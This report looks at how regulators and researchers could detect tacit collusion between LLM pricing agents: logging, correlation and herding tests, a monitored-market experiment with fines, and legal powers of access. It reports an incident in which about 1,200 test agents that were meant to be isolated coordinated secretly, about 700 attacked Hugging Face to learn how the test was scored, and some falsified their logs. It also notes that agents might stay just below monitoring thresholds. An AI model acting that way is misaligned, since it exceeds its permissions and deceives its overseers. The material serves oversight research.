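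Plans and messages are useful only if the logs are complete. Ren and colleagues list five elements that a reviewer needs to reconstruct a trading decision: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the link between the order and its purpose, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. The most complete study they reviewed recorded three of the five. Reasoning was among the most commonly recorded elements, but it is the least reliable because it is the agent's own account.

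Order-level records would be more useful if exchanges also required traders to report which model placed each order. An investigator could then check whether apparently unrelated accounts that sold at the same moment had used the same model.

### Methods that do not carry over

Regret audits need far more decisions than an LLM agent is likely to make, though they may still suit simple bidding programs in very fast markets. Strategy graphs don't work for LLM agents because there are too many possible price histories and an agent doesn't always respond to the same history in the same way.

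A ban on certain pricing rules is hard to enforce when no rule appears in the agent's code and an auditor can test the agent on only a tiny sample of the histories it could face.

Programs trained on known cartels would have to be retrained on proven cases of tacit collusion between LLM agents, and nobody has a set of such cases. The comparison with simulated Q-learning prices fails because LLM agents do not use Q-learning. An authority could simulate LLM agents instead, but the result would depend on the model and prompt it chose.

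### Why agents must be examined together

Testing agents one at a time can miss coordination between them. Ren and colleagues describe a similar problem in simulated lending, where every agent passed a fairness check individually but together they disadvantaged one group.

Agents may also act alike because they run on the same model. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, tested for this in a simulated auction with twenty models from nineteen developers, each deployed with three different prompts. They predicted each agent's bids from information about the orders, then checked whether the residuals were correlated across agents. The average correlation was 0.053 between two deployments of the same model (95 percent confidence interval 0.030 to 0.078) and about zero between different models. Sharing a model therefore had a detectable but very small effect,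 since a correlation of 0.053 accounts for about 0.3 percent of the variation in the residuals.

Honest bidders in a real market can be far more alike than this. Xu and colleagues also studied 24 days of auctions on Ethereum, a public blockchain, where firms called block builders bid to have their block of transactions added to the chain. They calculated the correlation threshold that would flag only 5 percent of honest pairs. It was 0.81 after they removed pairs that appeared to belong to the same operator, and 0.50 after they also removed pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same time. Using longer records did not lower the threshold much, because these correlations were not due to chance.

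The two results come from different kinds of bidders. Block builders do not run language models, so a market of LLM agents might need a different threshold. Xu and colleagues also could not confirm that all the remaining pairs were honest and independent.

An easier question is how many independent bidders a market has. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares. On one day of the Ethereum data, 40 bidding identities had an HHI of 0.0655, based on how often each had the highest bid, which is about as concentrated as a market with 15 equal bidders. When Xu and colleagues grouped the identities into 23 operators, the HHI rose to 0.2277, equivalent to only four or five equal bidders. Some builders had no operator label, so this grouping may be incomplete.

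Counting operators does not show how many of them use the same model. *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*, a study of AI agents by the French competition authority (Autorité de la concurrence), reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84 percent of the global market in May 2026. If sellers chose developers at random in proportion to the developers' market shares, any two sellers would have the same developer at least 23 percent of the time. In a market with five sellers, at least two would share a developer about 94 percent of the time or more. Developers' shares may be different among pricing agents, and one developer can offer several models, but an investigator should expect some overlap.

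Economists also have a standard measure of herding, the tendency of traders to take the same side of a trade. Suppose 80 of the 100 agents that traded a share bought it, while 55 percent of the agents' trades across all shares were purchases. The gap is 25 percentage points, but chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 points on average, which leaves 21 points of herding. None of the studies that Ren and colleagues reviewed had applied this measure to live trading by agents, although public contests in which models trade real money could provide the data. A high value would show that the agents traded in the same direction, but they might all have responded to the same news.

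### Settings without prices

Agents also share things that may have no price, such as computing time or a list of tasks. The collusion index used so far compares a market outcome with the Nash and monopoly levels. Outside markets, an investigator has to work out what independent agents would do, and who would be harmed if the agents departed from that.

Suppose two agents share a computer cluster, and each job is worth 12 minus the total number of jobs running, because crowding slows every job. If each agent considers only its own jobs, each runs 4 and gains 4 × 4 = 16. If both limit themselves to 3, each gains 3 × 6 = 18. The payoffs are the same as for the two traders who held back their orders, but here the restraint relieves crowding and harms nobody else. An index that ran from the independent outcome to the best joint outcome would give this cooperation the maximum score of 1. But if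 the cluster's owner auctioned computing time, agents that jointly held back their bids could reduce the owner's income.

If two agents stop competing for each other's tasks, they may have divided the work to avoid competition, or each may be doing what it does best. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had to make the same distinction in *Institutional AI*, for a simulated market where two LLM agents each decided how much of two products to make.

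They built on an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues. In one version, each firm could make one product at a cost of 40 and the other at 50, and its rival had the opposite costs. The price of each product was 100 minus half its total output. Firms acting independently would already specialise, making 46.7 units of their cheaper product and 26.7 of the other. Lin and colleagues' agents often specialised much more, with outputs of roughly 80 and 5.

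To measure the difference, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use the coefficient of variation (CV) of a firm's output across the two products:

excess specialisation = (observed CV − Nash CV) / Nash CV

The coefficient of variation is 0.27 for the independent firms and 0.88 for outputs of 80 and 5, so the excess is about 2.2. On the paper's collusion scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and also accounts for market concentration, any excess above 1.5 counts as severe. An investigator who expected independent firms to make equal amounts of both products would have mistaken ordinary specialisation for market division.

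The researchers could calculate the Nash CV because they knew the costs and demand. For a real system that allocates tasks, an investigator would first have to estimate how well each agent performs each kind of task, perhaps by running every agent alone on the same sample of tasks. The investigator would then calculate how the agents would divide the tasks if each chose independently.

### Testing a system of warnings and fines

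Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tested whether monitoring could stop agents from dividing the market. They wrote a "governance graph", a public set of rules that lists the statuses a firm can have, such as active, fined or suspended, and what moves it from one to another. One program checked for firms that changed output together, produced unusually similar amounts, dominated a product or specialised heavily. A second program issued warnings, fines of 35 to 100 percent of a round's profit, and suspensions. It recorded each decision and the evidence for it in a permanent log.

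The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both in pairs of the same model and in mixed pairs. It compared the monitored market with one that had no rules and one where the prompt prohibited collusion but nobody enforced the ban. Each version had 90 runs:

| | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
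| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The score fell for all six combinations of models, so the agents responded to the fines. But the system penalised concentration and specialisation, which are also what the collusion score measures. The experiment therefore shows that fines can change the behaviour they target, and provides much less evidence about whether the system can recognise tacit collusion. The researchers did not test whether a firm would punish a rival that was forced to compete harder.

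Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also did not report how often the system would penalise firms that were acting independently. It took action in 81 of 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines, so a high rate of false alarms could be expensive. They accept that agents might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds. They suggest adapting the system to shared resources by replacing the signals it monitors, but have not tested this.

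### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

Detailed logs helped investigators reconstruct an incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, the company ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their coordination was not tacit, because they communicated openly on a message board.

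Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

These records let them trace who started the board, when others joined, how the attack developed and how the agents organised themselves. One agent sent about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active, and recipients often passed work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work directly or indirectly from this coordinator. The agents' reasoning suggested that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

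The records also had gaps. The agents used other channels that the main data did not fully cover, and the investigators had to reconstruct when messages were sent. About 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained entries that an agent had successfully falsified, though only on a small scale. Because there was so much text, the investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read it, though they describe these tools as often unreliable. They estimate that this used about $400,000 of computing credits.

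Even complete logs may not reveal which agent was responsible for an outcome. Ren and colleagues cite a test of methods for finding what went wrong in failed runs by teams of agents. The best method identified the agent at fault 53.5 percent of the time and the step where things went wrong only 14.2 percent of the time. The falsified transcripts are also a good reason to store logs where the agents cannot change them.

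A similar investigation of tacit collusion would be harder because the agents would not have exchanged messages. Their logs might contain plans to keep prices high, but an investigator would need to rerun the agents to see whether they would punish a price cut. OpenAI also controlled all the agents in this incident and could share their records, whereas in an ordinary market each competitor would hold only its own agents' records.

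### Who could require access

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations according to who can impose controls:

- When one organisation runs all the agents, it can change or monitor the whole system by itself.
- When several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, they need controls that apply to all of them, because none can inspect the others' agents on its own.
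- When agents meet on the open internet, control depends on public infrastructure and collective action, such as common standards for identifying agents.

Reid and colleagues advise organisations to identify their situation before they deploy an agent, choose controls that fit it, and recognise which risks they cannot control alone. Shared platforms are probably the most promising setting for monitoring collusion. A marketplace could make sellers register their agents' operators and models, keep logs and allow tests as a condition of selling there. But a marketplace that earns a commission on every sale may not want to push prices down, so a public authority might have to require these measures.

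*AI agents*, a summary of the July 2026 opinion by France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, reports concerns that algorithmic collusion could arise in online shopping if agents begin to negotiate prices. The authority recommends applying existing law fully and trying non-binding measures before creating new rules. It also wants closer coordination between authorities and more technical analysis of AI agents, including through pilot projects, by bodies such as PEReN, the French state's centre of expertise on digital platforms.

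The opinion does not create a right to rerun a company's agents. The Autorité de la concurrence reports that it ran its own experiment on two AI agents to see how they recommend products and cite sources. An authority can test publicly available agents like this, but it cannot reproduce a seller's private pricing agent without the seller's prompts and records.

The European Commission has addressed the legal side of tacit collusion more directly. On 3 September 2026 it adopted guidelines on Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position, as the European Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU* explains. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), firms can hold such a position collectively through tacit coordination, without any agreement. The Commission considers whether:

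- the firms can arrive at a common understanding
- each can tell whether the others are keeping to it
- a credible deterrent discourages them from departing from it
- competitors and customers are too weak to upset it

The European Commission does not have to prove that a firm threatened or carried out retaliation. This removes one of the main difficulties in proving tacit collusion, since an effective threat may never be used. A forced-deviation test could provide evidence of a deterrent by showing that a price cut would lose money. The legal standard is also looser than Tran and Yu's test. The Commission accepts that the prospect of a return to normal competition may be deterrent enough, while Tran and Yu look for a response stronger than an ordinary competitor's.

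However, holding a dominant position is lawful, so the Commission must also prove an abuse. The guidelines mainly concern conduct that excludes competitors, but their principles for establishing dominance also apply to excessive pricing cases. The Commission says authorities have rarely used Article 102 against tacit coordination, but that algorithms may lead to more such cases. The guidelines explain how to assess a case but do not give the Commission access to anyone's AI agents. Its powers to demand information and inspect businesses come from a separate regulation.

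British law comes closer to a right to rerun agents. Under *Part 1 Digital Markets* of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority can require a firm to perform a specified test or change its usual conduct to generate information. This power is for the authority's work on digital markets and is not a general tool for investigating collusion.

A right to rerun agents is also of little use if the firm has deleted the logs or the developer has withdrawn the model. The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but Ren and colleagues note that algorithmic trading is not on its list of high-risk uses. Even if the rule applied to pricing agents, six months could be too short, because the full rise in margins at German petrol stations took more than a year to appear.
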